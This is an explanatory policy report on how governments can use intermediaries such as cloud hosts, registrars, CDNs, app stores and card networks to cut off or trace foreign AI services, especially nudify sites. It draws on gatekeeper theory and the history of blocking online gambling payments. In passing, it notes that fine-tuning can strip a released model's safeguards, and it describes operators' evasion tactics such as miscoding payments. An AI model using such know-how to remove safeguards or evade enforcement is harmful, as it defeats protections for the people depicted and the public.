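# Intermediaries as control points for AI services that operate across borders

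## How an AI service depends on other companies

An AI service is a website, app or programming interface through which people use an AI model, usually one running on somebody else's computers. The operator is the person or company that runs the service for its users. Operators rarely own everything their service needs. They rent servers, buy a web address, take card payments through a bank, and often start from a model another company trained. An intermediary is a company that carries, hosts, sells or collects payment for a service it does not run. If the operator cannot cheaply replace that company, and a government has power over it, the intermediary is also a chokepoint.

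Several research groups have mapped these dependencies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organization "upstream" of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and call the recipient "downstream". Their dataset links 4,520 organizations. They started with searches on 36 large model developers, mostly in news articles and press releases, so an operator who avoids publicity is unlikely to appear in it. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sort participants by what they contribute: infrastructure, data, models, specialist services or the product that the user sees. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) started with abusive image services and produced a wider list that includes search engines, advertising platforms, app stores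 and payment processors. The wider list is more useful to a government looking for something it can shut off.

A single paid request to an AI service can pass through several companies. For example, a customer might buy ten dollars' worth of credits on a website, upload a photograph and get an altered picture back. The best-measured businesses of this type are nudify services, which use AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 such sites, which together have more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Much is therefore known about the companies that handle these requests, but *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that a participant in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the part it manages.

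### The model file and the computer that runs it

The picture comes from a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer trains the model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until the results improve. Running the model, which engineers call inference, applies the weights to each new request without changing them. Training a leading model takes a great deal of capital. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) cites reported AI investment of $60–65 billion at Meta. An operator can avoid that expense by using an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

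Nudify tools typically build on open image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Ding and colleagues note that the sites do not specify which model they use, so this is harder to establish for a given site. The model file probably came from a repository, a website where people store and share models and modified versions of them. Hugging Face is the best known. A repository's operator can see which account uploaded a file and roughly how often people download it, and can take the file down, but cannot remove copies that people have already made. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can remove a released model's safeguards through fine-tuning, a short round of further training. The original developer may have no remaining role. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government can run the open-weight models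 OpenAI released in August 2025 on isolated networks, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate.

Copying a model's weights costs little more than the storage and bandwidth, but running them can be expensive, and the difference is greatest for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte, which is common. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures and warns that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running the model. An ordinary two-terabyte drive can hold the compressed version, but a model has to be in fast memory to run at a useful speed. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes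 of fast memory, so holding the compressed weights alone would take 18 H100s.

This difference explains much of the interest in computing power as a point of control. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats the standard argument that computing hardware is detectable, suppliers can withhold it, regulators can count it, and few companies make it. Governments have far fewer ways to control a published file. The argument is weaker for image models, because many of them fit on one gaming card. The need for hardware would stop a small operator from offering Kimi but would barely hinder a nudify site.

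An operator without hardware can rent a server from a cloud provider and load the model onto it. The provider knows who pays the bill, how large the machine is and how much traffic it handles, and it can shut the machine down, but it does not ordinarily look at what the customer is computing. Alternatively, the operator can pay per request to use a model that another company already runs. Many companies offer this for popular open-weight models, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats them as a market in which different providers sell access to nominally the same model.

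A company that runs an AI model for its customers sees far more of their activity than one that only rents them servers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer their business customers. All four meter each request and tie it to an authenticated account, and most can report which region handled it. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days under its standard terms. The companies can also slow an account down or cut it off.

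None of this establishes who the account holder really is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to verify its customers' identities and keep records of the verification. Banks have long worked under such rules, and Ansari describes proposals to extend them to companies that sell computing power.

### Delivery, discovery and payment

The customer reaches the site through its domain name, the readable address typed into a browser. The internet's directory system translates that name into the numerical address of a server. Operators buy domain names from registrars, which hold whatever name and payment details the buyer gave. A registrar can also suspend a domain, which stops the address from working even if the server is still running. Of the 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined, 65 used the same registrar, Namecheap.

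A content delivery network (CDN) often sits between the visitor and the server, speeding up delivery and shielding the site from attack. It sees visitors' network addresses, usually handles their traffic in readable form, and can stop serving the site at any time. Cloudflare was the CDN for 104 of the 181 sites, and another 28 sat behind Vercel, which hosts the visible front end of websites. In a separate audit, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos found that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered 62 of 85 nudify sites, and that 53 had Google's sign-in button. The institute found nothing to suggest that the infrastructure companies knew what they were supporting. It also cautions that the same tools let an operator switch providers quickly, so a large market share does not by itself make a company hard to replace.

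The site may depend on two more companies to reach the customer. The customer's internet provider carries the connection, can usually tell which domain the customer is requesting, and can block it. If the service comes as a phone app, Apple or Google distributes it, knows which developer account it came from, and can remove it from the app store.

The institute traced the sources of 161 million visits made to the ten busiest nudify sites over three months. About 52 percent were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or had saved it. Search engines brought 25 percent, links on other websites 16 percent, and social media and display advertising together about 6 percent. A search engine company can see the query and the click, and it can drop a site from its results. Removal would not directly affect visitors who already had the address, though they must have learned it somewhere,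 and traffic figures do not show where.

The site also depends on payment companies to collect the ten dollars. In a card payment, the customer's bank sends the money over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments for the merchant and gives it access to the network. Small merchants often use a payment processor such as Stripe, which handles this arrangement for them. These companies see the merchant's stated name and line of business, the amount and the time, but not the photograph. They can close the merchant's account, and the site then has to find another way to charge.

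Many nudify sites seem to have found indirect ways to take payment. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue detected Square's name or code on 39 sites and PayPal's on 20, but did not confirm that either company was processing payments there. When its researchers traced the payment process by hand on 28 sites, they found card buttons that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries, so what looked like a normal Visa checkout settled in cryptocurrency. At least four of the 28 sites took Telegram Stars, a currency within the Telegram messaging app that people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store.

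### Four kinds of deployment

The nudify site is only one way to offer a model to the public. An intermediary that is vital to one kind of deployment may be irrelevant to another, and much of the confusion in arguments about "blocking AI" comes from failing to distinguish between kinds of deployment.

A **foreign provider** trains a model and serves it to customers itself. Moonshot AI does this with Kimi, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* links to the company's web products, downloads and programming interface. Such a provider is identifiable, has a reputation and usually wants to keep selling, all of which give governments outside its home country some influence over it.

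A **rented-server operator**, often anonymous, runs an open-weight model on rented machines and charges for access. Most nudify sites appear to work this way. The operator has little invested in any one domain or server.

A local user downloads a model and runs it on their own machine. Once the download finishes, there is no operator, no payment and no log outside the home. Ansari therefore treats local use as a gap that commercial providers' controls do not cover. However, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the free software people use to run models at home, finds that local use still relies on model registries, file formats and conversion scripts, largely under terms set by Hugging Face.

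**Peer-to-peer network.** Many owners pool their computers, software assigns the work, and users often pay in cryptocurrency tokens. *PolyLink* (2025) describes a design in which users pay tokens for each request, "workers" lend idle graphics chips, model providers place their models on those machines, and validators deposit tokens and score the quality of the answers. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) describes an existing network, Bittensor, that pays participants in its own token according to how much their models contribute. Computer owners may cheat, and checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it again. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) therefore proposes occasional audits and delayed payment, so that owners who cheat can expect to lose more than they gain. A peer-to-peer network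 is the fullest form of decentralized AI deployment, because no single company in one jurisdiction controls the model, the computers and access to them together.

The same model can appear in all four. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and has also put the weights on Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) says this is for independent deployment. Cutting off Moonshot's own service in one country would leave every other copy running.

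| Intermediary | Foreign provider | Rented-server operator | Local user | Peer-to-peer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | No, it has its own weights | To obtain the model | To obtain the model | To get models onto members' machines |
| Cloud or hosting company | Yes, unless it owns data centers | Yes | No | Not for the model; often for a website |
| Domain registrar and CDN | Yes | Yes | No | Usually, for the site where people join |
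| App store | For its phone app | Optional | Rarely | Optional |
| Search, social media, advertising | Helpful | Important for new customers | To find models and software | To recruit users and machine owners |
| Card network and acquiring bank | Yes, for paying customers | Often, though cryptocurrency can replace them | No | Only where people buy tokens by card |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | No | If it takes cryptocurrency | No | Yes, to turn tokens into ordinary money |
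| Internet provider | Yes | Yes | For the download only | Yes, for users and machine owners |

### Why not go after the operator?

A government could in principle bypass these companies and pursue whoever runs the service. That may be realistic for a foreign provider with a known address, but if the operator uses rented servers, the government must first find out who it is. In the survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, privacy services hid the owner's identity on 144 of the 181 domains. The researchers managed to identify 14 companies, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was registered solely in a jurisdiction with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites had registrations in both England and Belize, and terms of service governed by Estonian law. It also used one company to collect the money and a separate one to provide the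 service.

Once investigators have an operator's name, they still need a foreign authority to hand over records, and then a foreign court to enforce an order or approve an extradition, perhaps in a country where the conduct is not a crime. These requests commonly take months, while an operator can put a copy of the site on a new domain in an afternoon. Some operators have copies ready. The institute found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an owner. The law may also not be aimed at operators. Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws on AI-made intimate images and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or developers, while the great majority target the individuals who make, solicit or share the pictures.

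Technical controls inside the service do not solve the problem either, because the operator would have to apply them. Ansari rates 15 of 20 possible controls on running models as having a commercial basis today, but they are ready to use only where the company serving the model cooperates.

An intermediary is easier to deal with because it usually has a registered office, often a license, and a large lawful business it does not want to risk for one customer. It can also act fast. Ding and colleagues recount that Mr.DeepFakes, a site for sharing sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a "critical service provider" permanently withdrew its service. The site's closing notice also blamed a loss of data. Nobody has publicly identified the provider, so it is unknown whether a government had any part in its decision.

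## What makes an intermediary an effective control point

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to the liability of private third parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. The article's starting cases include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An acquiring bank that handles card payments for a nudify site is in a similar position, because the site needs the bank's cooperation and the bank can refuse.

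Kraakman argued that this kind of liability succeeds only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. The gatekeeper does not already have enough reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
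4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The first reason to rely on an intermediary is that penalties do not deter the operator, and they rarely deter the anonymous operators abroad who run many AI services of concern. A bigger difficulty is that operators can switch intermediaries. If a registrar suspends a domain, the operator can buy another from a competitor the same day. Misuse can also be hard to detect, since a cloud provider, for example, does not ordinarily look at what its customers compute.

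Some legal scholars doubt that a state can ever show that the conditions hold. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to establish. That article is about corporate wrongdoing, where the state can usually find the company and its managers, but the state often cannot find wrongdoers online. *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (MacCarthy, 2010) reports that the usual case for using intermediaries online is that governments cannot easily find the wrongdoers, while intermediaries can monitor their own systems and are therefore the "least-cost avoider". How far this argument holds depends on what a given intermediary can see.

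### Why governments turn to local companies

In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law that required internet providers to disable access to child sexual abuse material within five business days of a notice from the state's attorney general. The law applied even when the material was hosted on another continent. *Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) uses it to explain why a government might choose one point of control on the network over another.

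Zittrain divided the path of data into five stages: the source, the source's internet provider, the networks in the middle, the recipient's internet provider and the recipient. The source usually bears the clearest legal responsibility, but it may be anonymous or abroad. Its provider is often abroad too, and an activity that mainstream hosts refuse can move to obscure hosts that visitors can reach just as easily. Recipients are more likely to be in the prosecutors' own country, but prosecutors have to pursue them one at a time.

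That leaves the recipient's own internet provider, which is local almost by definition and has equipment and assets that a court can reach. There are also few large providers. In 2000 the top four in the United States had just over half of the market by revenue. Zittrain expected control through these providers to work better than earlier approaches, despite serious objections to Pennsylvania's law. A federal court later struck that law down, as beSpacific's *Regulating Internet Content* notes.

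Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu generalized the argument in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, a response to writers of the 1990s who had expected the internet to escape territorial law. According to a review by Movius (2007), they argue that governments still exert control by coercing local intermediaries.

*Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) recounts two of the book's examples. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to block French visitors from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo replied that it could not do this without removing the auctions for everyone. But it had assets in France that the authorities could seize, and it eventually took the auctions down. The other example is Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea whose occupants tried to establish a haven for companies escaping regulation. The venture failed partly because other companies would not cooperate with businesses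 based there, and even a server beyond any government's reach is of little use unless others will connect it and pay it.

Kerr found the argument persuasive but thought Goldsmith and Wu had chosen favorable cases. The review lists counterexamples. Spam made up about two-thirds of email at the time, and the Filipino author of the "Love Bug" virus, which caused billions of dollars in damage, never faced charges because the Philippines had no suitable law. Kerr suggested that enforcement depends on four things: whom the law regulates, how much compliance it needs, which side is currently ahead technically, and how expensive and politically difficult enforcement is. Businesses are easier to regulate than individuals, and the general public is easier to influence than people determined to break the law.

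This last distinction matters for AI services because a modest obstacle may put off a curious visitor to a nudify site but have almost no effect on the operator, who has a business to protect and time to look for a way around it.

### Cutting off and watching

A government can use an intermediary to cut off a service or to learn who is behind it. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) call the first use the "chokepoint effect" and the second the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else.

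Farrell and Newman's theory about conflict between states starts with the shape of economic networks. Each new member of a network gains most by joining the hub that others already use, so a few hubs grow much larger than the rest. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, began in 1977 with roughly 500 firms in 22 countries and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A bank that loses access to it has great difficulty making international payments, although nobody designed it as an instrument of coercion.

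In Farrell and Newman's account, a government has power over a large hub only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that jurisdiction. The United States and its allies had both in financial messaging, so together they could watch the traffic and exclude participants. American authorities could also obtain information from the large internet companies, but they had no comparable institutions for ordering those companies to cut another country off.

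*A History of Online Gatekeeping*, a later article by Zittrain, likewise describes regulators conscripting intermediaries both to remove access to material and to identify wrongdoers. These uses can conflict. A payment company that closes an operator's account interrupts the operator's income, but it also stops collecting records that might identify the operator, so an investigator may prefer to leave the account open for a few months. An intermediary that is poor at stopping a service can still help identify its operator. A registrar is easy to replace, for instance, but its payment records may reveal the operator's name.

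Farrell and Newman do not expect the same concentration in markets for commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. This limit matters for AI services because card payments clearly depend on a shared network, whereas renting an ordinary server is closer to buying a commodity.

### Five properties to assess

These theories overlap a good deal. Taken together, they suggest five properties to check before a government relies on an intermediary.

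**Legal reach** is a government's practical ability to make the company comply. It is greater when the company has an office, assets or a license in the country. A few governments can reach far beyond their borders. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no American presence. The penalties were effective because so much of global finance runs through the United States. Most governments have to rely on the banks and internet providers that operate in their territory, though they can also try to change the network. *Infrastructural power* describes six strategies that states use, including paying for new connections that bypass a hub and creating smaller local hubs.

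**Concentration** depends on how many companies would have to refuse an operator before it lost a function. The relevant measure is how many other companies would accept the operator if its current supplier dropped it. Market share is a poor measure because an operator can often switch suppliers quickly.

An intermediary must also be able to **recognize the target**. The Laboratorium (2023), a law blog, outlines an economic model of this problem. In the model, a platform knows only the probability that each item is harmful. It can remove an item, leave it up, or pay to find out whether it is harmful. Suppose a hosting company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 2 percent chance of belonging to an abusive service. Closing them all would, on average, stop 20 abusive services and cut off 980 lawful customers. Investigating every account first would spare the lawful customers, but at $100 an account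 it would cost $100,000, or $5,000 for each abusive service found.

The intermediary does not always have to identify the services itself, because a regulator or court can supply a list of names. Any service that wants customers has to be findable, and officials can usually find it too. Goldsmith said in an interview with the Hoover Institution that if Chinese users can locate foreign anti-censorship software, so can their government. The same reasoning applies to a nudify site that advertises, but not to somebody who runs a model at home without telling anyone.

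**Replacement time** is how long an operator needs to restore a function after an intermediary cuts it off. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a chapter by Natasha Tusikov, who studies private regulation of the internet, argues that payment services can be hard to replace because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal control so much of the market. The business can take longer to recover than the function. An operator can register a new domain in minutes, but visitors who typed or saved the old address have to learn the new one.

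The remaining property is the **harm to lawful users**. This includes over-blocking, where a measure aimed at unlawful services or users also cuts off lawful ones. One site on Pennsylvania's list belonged to a customer of terra.es, a large Spanish host. Many unrelated customers shared the site's IP address, so blocking that address would have cut off all of them. The internet provider WorldCom avoided this by persuading terra.es to remove the page. WorldCom also said it could not separate Pennsylvanians from its other customers, so the blocks it did impose applied to subscribers everywhere.

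Even without a block, lawful users can be harmed if companies respond to legal risk by refusing whole categories of customer. The digital-rights group CDT (2012) discusses how governments affect free expression, privacy and innovation when they make intermediaries liable or give them gatekeeping duties.

These properties can conflict. Concentration makes an intermediary harder to replace, but it also means that more lawful users depend on it. The potential harm to those users depends largely on how precisely the intermediary can target a service. A CDN that closes one customer's account affects that customer and its visitors, while an internet provider that blocks the CDN's shared addresses may affect thousands of unrelated sites.

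### Four ways to move an intermediary

Even an ideally placed intermediary needs a reason to act. Land, in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, sorts the techniques states use into command and control, intermediary liability and extra-legal influence. Conditions on a license or on market access are a useful addition to this list, since banks in particular respond to them.

**Liability** means that an intermediary may have to pay damages or face prosecution if it fails to act. The state does not have to name each target, so liability can reach many of them, but the intermediary must judge doubtful cases and has a reason to remove too much. Legislators can choose how much liability to impose. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies from many claims over what their users post. American copyright law gives hosts conditional protection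 from damages if they promptly remove material after a proper notice. Criminal liability is less precise. Bavarian prosecutors once charged the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary over illegal material in newsgroups that the company carried. They won a conviction, but an appeal court overturned it.

A **direct order** names the target, so the intermediary does not have to identify it. But officials have to find and document each service, and do so again when it moves. In July 2002, for example, the Pennsylvania attorney general's office sent WorldCom informal notices asking it to block certain sites, and WorldCom refused. The attorney general then obtained a court order covering five sites. By the time WorldCom complied, hosts had already disabled some of them, perhaps because WorldCom had alerted the hosts. WorldCom blocked two others. The judge had acted on the attorney general's evidence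 alone, without hearing from the people who ran the sites.

With a **license or sanctions condition**, the state makes an intermediary's permission to do business depend on how it treats its customers. A bank that ignores the condition risks far more than the profit from one account, so it will usually build a system for checking customers in advance. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require companies to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish violations they find. It presents these rules as promising for regulators short of resources, but warns that bad design could give private companies broad, unaccountable authority.

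**Informal pressure** covers requests, warnings and negotiated agreements that have no legal force, or none that anybody has invoked. In January 2012 millions of people protested online against the Stop Online Piracy Act, an American bill that would have given copyright and trademark owners more power over websites, and Congress dropped it. According to Tusikov's *Chokepoints*, a small group of large companies then used private "handshake agreements", which the United States and other governments tacitly supported, to carry out much of what the bill had proposed. Tusikov found in *Internet Firms as Global Regulators* that American, British and European Commission officials played a central part in pressing the companies to sign. The agreements also extended enforcement from individual advertisements for counterfeit goods to the entire websites that carried them.

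Informal pressure is fast and needs no new law, but an intermediary can refuse, as WorldCom did. Informal pressure also leaves people with little to appeal against. Zittrain called informal blocking requests "deeply troubling" because users would not know that the government had acted. The method probably works best when the company has little to gain from the customer and a lot to lose from bad publicity. In those cases, it can be hard to tell whether the state influenced the company.

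### How much a cut-off costs the operator

A simple model shows why replacement time has so much influence on the result. Suppose a service depends on some function, such as card payments. It has the function for T days, an intermediary cuts it off, and the operator takes d days to find a replacement. The cycle then repeats. The share of time for which the service has the function is

A = T / (T + d).

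Let R be the service's monthly revenue when the function always works, and r the share of revenue that survives without it, for instance because some customers will pay in cryptocurrency. Average monthly revenue is then

R[A + (1 − A)r].

The following numbers are invented. The service earns R = $100,000 a month and has fixed costs of $40,000 a month. When it cannot take cards, it keeps a fraction r = 0.2 of its revenue. It loses a new payment company T = 30 days after finding it.

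| Replacement time | Share of time with card payments | Average monthly revenue | Left after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 91% | about $92,700 | about $52,700 |
| 30 days | 50% | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Never replaced | 0% in the long run | $20,000 | a loss of $20,000 |

An operator that loses its payment company every month can tolerate the disruption if it finds a replacement within three days, and it stays profitable even if finding one takes a month. In these cases, the service closes only when there is no replacement.

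Revenue equals fixed costs when A is 0.25, so the service fails if it can take cards for less than a quarter of the time. With 30 days between replacement and the next cut-off, replacement would have to take more than 90 days to make the service fail. If replacement took only three days, the authorities would have to cut off each new payment company within a day of its starting work. Only the ratio of d to T affects revenue, so doubling the replacement time has the same effect as halving the time until the next cut-off. However, faster cut-offs require constant work on each service, while a rule that all the likely replacements follow can lengthen the replacement time.

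The surviving revenue limits both approaches. If this service could keep 40 percent of its revenue without cards, even a permanent card cut-off would not close it. Real values of r vary widely, and operators seldom publish them. *Internet Payment Blockades* (2015) gives one of the few public figures. WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, put its loss at 95 percent of revenue when payment companies stopped serving it, which corresponds to an r of 0.05.

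 The blockade seriously threatened the site's existence, according to *Internet Payment Blockades*, yet WikiLeaks stayed online.

WikiLeaks is also an example of an operator that does not seek profit, a case the model leaves out. Volunteers, activists and people with a political sponsor may carry on at a loss for years. Profit-seeking operators also learn. After the second or third cut-off they may keep a spare account ready, which reduces d from weeks to hours. Investigators can learn too, which shortens T.

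The model also omits two ways other people may respond. Cut-offs may deter somebody from starting a similar service, which never shows up in the revenue of existing ones. But a rival may pick up the customers of a service that closes, leaving the public no better off even though one operator is ruined. The model also assumes that all the customers return as soon as the function does. If many of them give up, repeated short interruptions will do more damage than the table shows.

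### When a chokepoint has held

Companies and governments often report the number of accounts closed or sites blocked, but these figures measure effort. A control point should be considered effective only if the targeted activity fell relative to a comparison, the fall lasted, activity moving elsewhere did not cancel it out, and the burden on lawful users was known.

The comparison is necessary because online services come and go for many reasons. Suppose visits to a group of sites fall by 40 percent after their suppliers cut them off, while visits to similar sites that kept their suppliers fall by 30 percent over the same months. Most of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The choice of comparison sites also matters, because if customers move to them from the targeted sites, the gap between the two groups will exaggerate the success of the measure.

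How long a fall must last is partly a matter of judgment, but it should at least outlast the time an operator needs to find a replacement. A shorter fall may be only an outage. Kerr argues that the success of online enforcement can be measured accurately only in the near term, because technology, law and habits keep changing. A finding that a chokepoint held should therefore give the dates it covers. It should also state what the enforcement was meant to achieve. Kerr observes that copyright law can succeed with modest compliance, since it only has to leave creators with enough sales, while a censorship system fails if millions of people get around it.

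Displacement occurs when activity moves to another provider, site or payment method after an intervention instead of stopping. It is rarely complete. If a site loses 100,000 users and 60,000 move to other sites, the intervention has still had a substantial effect, provided the other 40,000 have not moved somewhere researchers cannot see. The closure of Mr.DeepFakes is not enough to establish such an effect, because it does not show how many of the site's users went elsewhere.

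The condition on lawful users requires that someone know how much lawful use is blocked, but it sets no maximum. A government might reasonably accept more over-blocking to stop child sexual abuse material than to enforce a licensing rule, but it cannot make that choice if nobody has measured the over-blocking. Measuring it is difficult because the users affected may not know that a block exists. When WorldCom's customers tried to reach a blocked address, their software reported only a failed connection, so lawful users had no way of knowing they had something to complain about.

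## Card payments and the record from online gambling

American banks began refusing card payments to online casinos around 2000, so payment controls have a record of more than two decades. Like a nudify site, an online casino can operate from abroad, delivers its product over the internet, and has to collect money from customers in countries that may forbid what it sells.

### How a card payment works

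Suppose a customer in Ohio wants to deposit $50 at a poker site whose owner lives in Costa Rica. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe five parties to such a payment: the customer, the merchant, the merchant's acquiring bank, the card network and the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The payment goes through these steps:

1. The customer types a card number into the site. The first six digits identify the issuing bank, or issuer.
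2. The site passes the number and the amount to its acquiring bank.
3. The acquiring bank sends an authorization request over the Visa or Mastercard network to the issuer.
4. The issuer approves or refuses, often while the customer waits. If it approves, it sets the $50 aside.
5. About a day later the issuer sends the money to the acquiring bank, which pays the merchant and keeps a fee.

The issuer never deals with the poker site. It receives only the payment request, which contains the amount, the acquiring bank's identity and country, and a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business. The code is 7995 for gambling and 5912 for drug stores. The acquiring bank assigns the code when it opens the merchant's account, and every request from that account includes it.

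GAO's *Internet Gambling* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains how card issuers use the gambling code. In the late 1990s Visa and Mastercard began requiring online casinos to send the code with a marker for online sales. An issuer can refuse any payment request that has both, without having to identify the casino, by programming its own systems or having the network or a processing company do it.

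Card networks and banks can also turn gambling businesses away when they apply for merchant accounts. American Express and Discover issued their own cards and signed up their own merchants, and both refused gambling businesses. Visa and Mastercard left the decision to their member banks, some of which were in countries where online gambling was legal and growing. GAO reviewed 162 gambling sites in the summer of 2002 and found American Express or Discover advertised on only eight. About 85 percent of the sites advertised Mastercard, and a similar share advertised Visa. An advertised card may not have worked, but the difference suggests that refusing merchants at the application stage leaves fewer gambling payments to block later.

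### How miscoding defeats the block

An online casino that uses the right code can expect American issuers to refuse most of its customers, so it has a strong reason to use a wrong one, a practice known as miscoding. Some casinos told the acquiring bank that they were in another line of business. Others opened an account for a lawful business and moved into gambling later, or paid another merchant to put the transactions through its account. In each case the issuer receives a request that looks like an ordinary purchase and cannot immediately tell that it is for gambling. One bank official told GAO that some disguised payments are discovered only by chance.

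Online payment companies created another gap, which people could use without lying. A customer could pay PayPal by card and then pay the casino from the PayPal balance, so the card issuer saw only the payment to PayPal.

The card networks responded with test purchases. One network's staff sampled gambling sites, submitted dummy payments and checked how they were coded. If the code was wrong, the acquiring bank had 30 days to correct it and could be fined $25,000 for each merchant outlet. By the end of 2002 the network had imposed more than $100,000 in penalties on six banks. Issuers could also reverse miscoded payments they discovered later. One told GAO that it had reversed "hundreds of thousands" of them and put several casinos out of business. A reversal can hurt a casino more than a refused payment, because the casino may already have paid out winnings.

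Even accurate merchant category codes can be too broad to separate harmful services from ordinary ones. A nudify site and an ordinary photo editor could both truthfully call themselves software sellers, so a card issuer that refused the whole category would cut off both.

### Voluntary blocking and the Citibank settlement

American issuers started blocking gambling payments largely to protect themselves. The legal status of online gambling was unclear, and customers who lost money sometimes refused to pay their card bills. One bank sued a customer over her gambling debts, and she countersued, arguing that the bank had let her use the card for something illegal in her state. They settled before trial, and the gambling sites had to pay the bank. GAO interviewed eight large issuers that together accounted for more than 80 percent of Visa and Mastercard purchases in the United States. All eight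 had adopted blocking policies between early 2000 and June 2002.

The best-known agreement came in the last of those months. Citibank, the country's largest card issuer, settled an investigation by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, by promising to block online gambling payments. CBS News' *Citibank Drops Its Poker Face* notes that the promise covered all Citibank cards, not just those of New Yorkers, and that Bank of America, MBNA and Chase Manhattan had already begun blocking. Citibank also agreed to pay $400,000 to groups that help problem gamblers, according to Las Vegas Sun's *Citibank OKs pact to block Net gambling* (2002). The settlement required no new law, and it was probably much easier to get because Citibank's competitors had already made the same choice for commercial reasons.

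The blocks did affect the casinos. Some operators estimated that issuers were refusing four out of five card payments. Analysts at the investment bank Bear Stearns thought the blocks could reduce the industry's worldwide revenue in 2003 from $5.0 billion to about $4.2 billion. In their forecast, the industry would still grow that year, but by 20 percent instead of 43 percent. GAO did not measure what happened next.

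PayPal served 260 gambling merchants, and its business with them grew as card companies blocked direct payments, Spitzer said in Associated Press' *New York Online Gambling Case Settled* (2002). PayPal appeared on two-thirds of the sites in GAO's survey. Some sites suggested it to customers whose cards had failed, or offered a bonus for using it. Spitzer then reached a settlement with PayPal too, and eBay, which was buying PayPal, said the service would stop handling gambling payments after the purchase. Casinos still had other ways to take payment, as about 47 percent of the surveyed sites advertised Western Union and 28 percent took money orders.

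The research firm H2 Gambling Capital estimated that the US offshore market was worth $6 billion by 2006 (Statista, *U.S. offshore internet gambling market between 2003 and 2010*, 2010). GAO had reported that Americans supplied 50 to 70 percent of the industry's revenue, which would put their share of the $4.2 billion forecast for 2003 at $2.1–2.9 billion. The 2003 and 2006 figures may not cover the same things, but they are hard to reconcile with a lasting fall in the market. Voluntary blocking seems to have slowed the business for a while and pushed it toward other payment methods.

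### The 2006 Act and the companies that left

President Bush signed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act on October 13, 2006. The Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules obliging banks and card networks to identify and block such payments. The regulators did not finish those rules until November 2008, and banks had until June 2010 to comply.

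The rules were hard to apply because the Act did not settle which bets were unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Remote Gaming and the Gambling Industry* points out that the Act neither outlawed remote gambling nor clarified the older laws that prosecutors relied on, such as the Wire Act of 1961. States and Indian tribes could still offer online gambling within their own territory under certain conditions, and most states allowed remote betting on horse races. To judge a payment correctly, a bank had to know what the bet was, where the customer was and which state's law applied. GAO had warned in 2002 that the card codes contained none of this information. The regulators also declined to give banks a list of unlawful operators. A bank could refuse every payment under the gambling code, but it would then block lawful bets and still miss casinos that used a different code.

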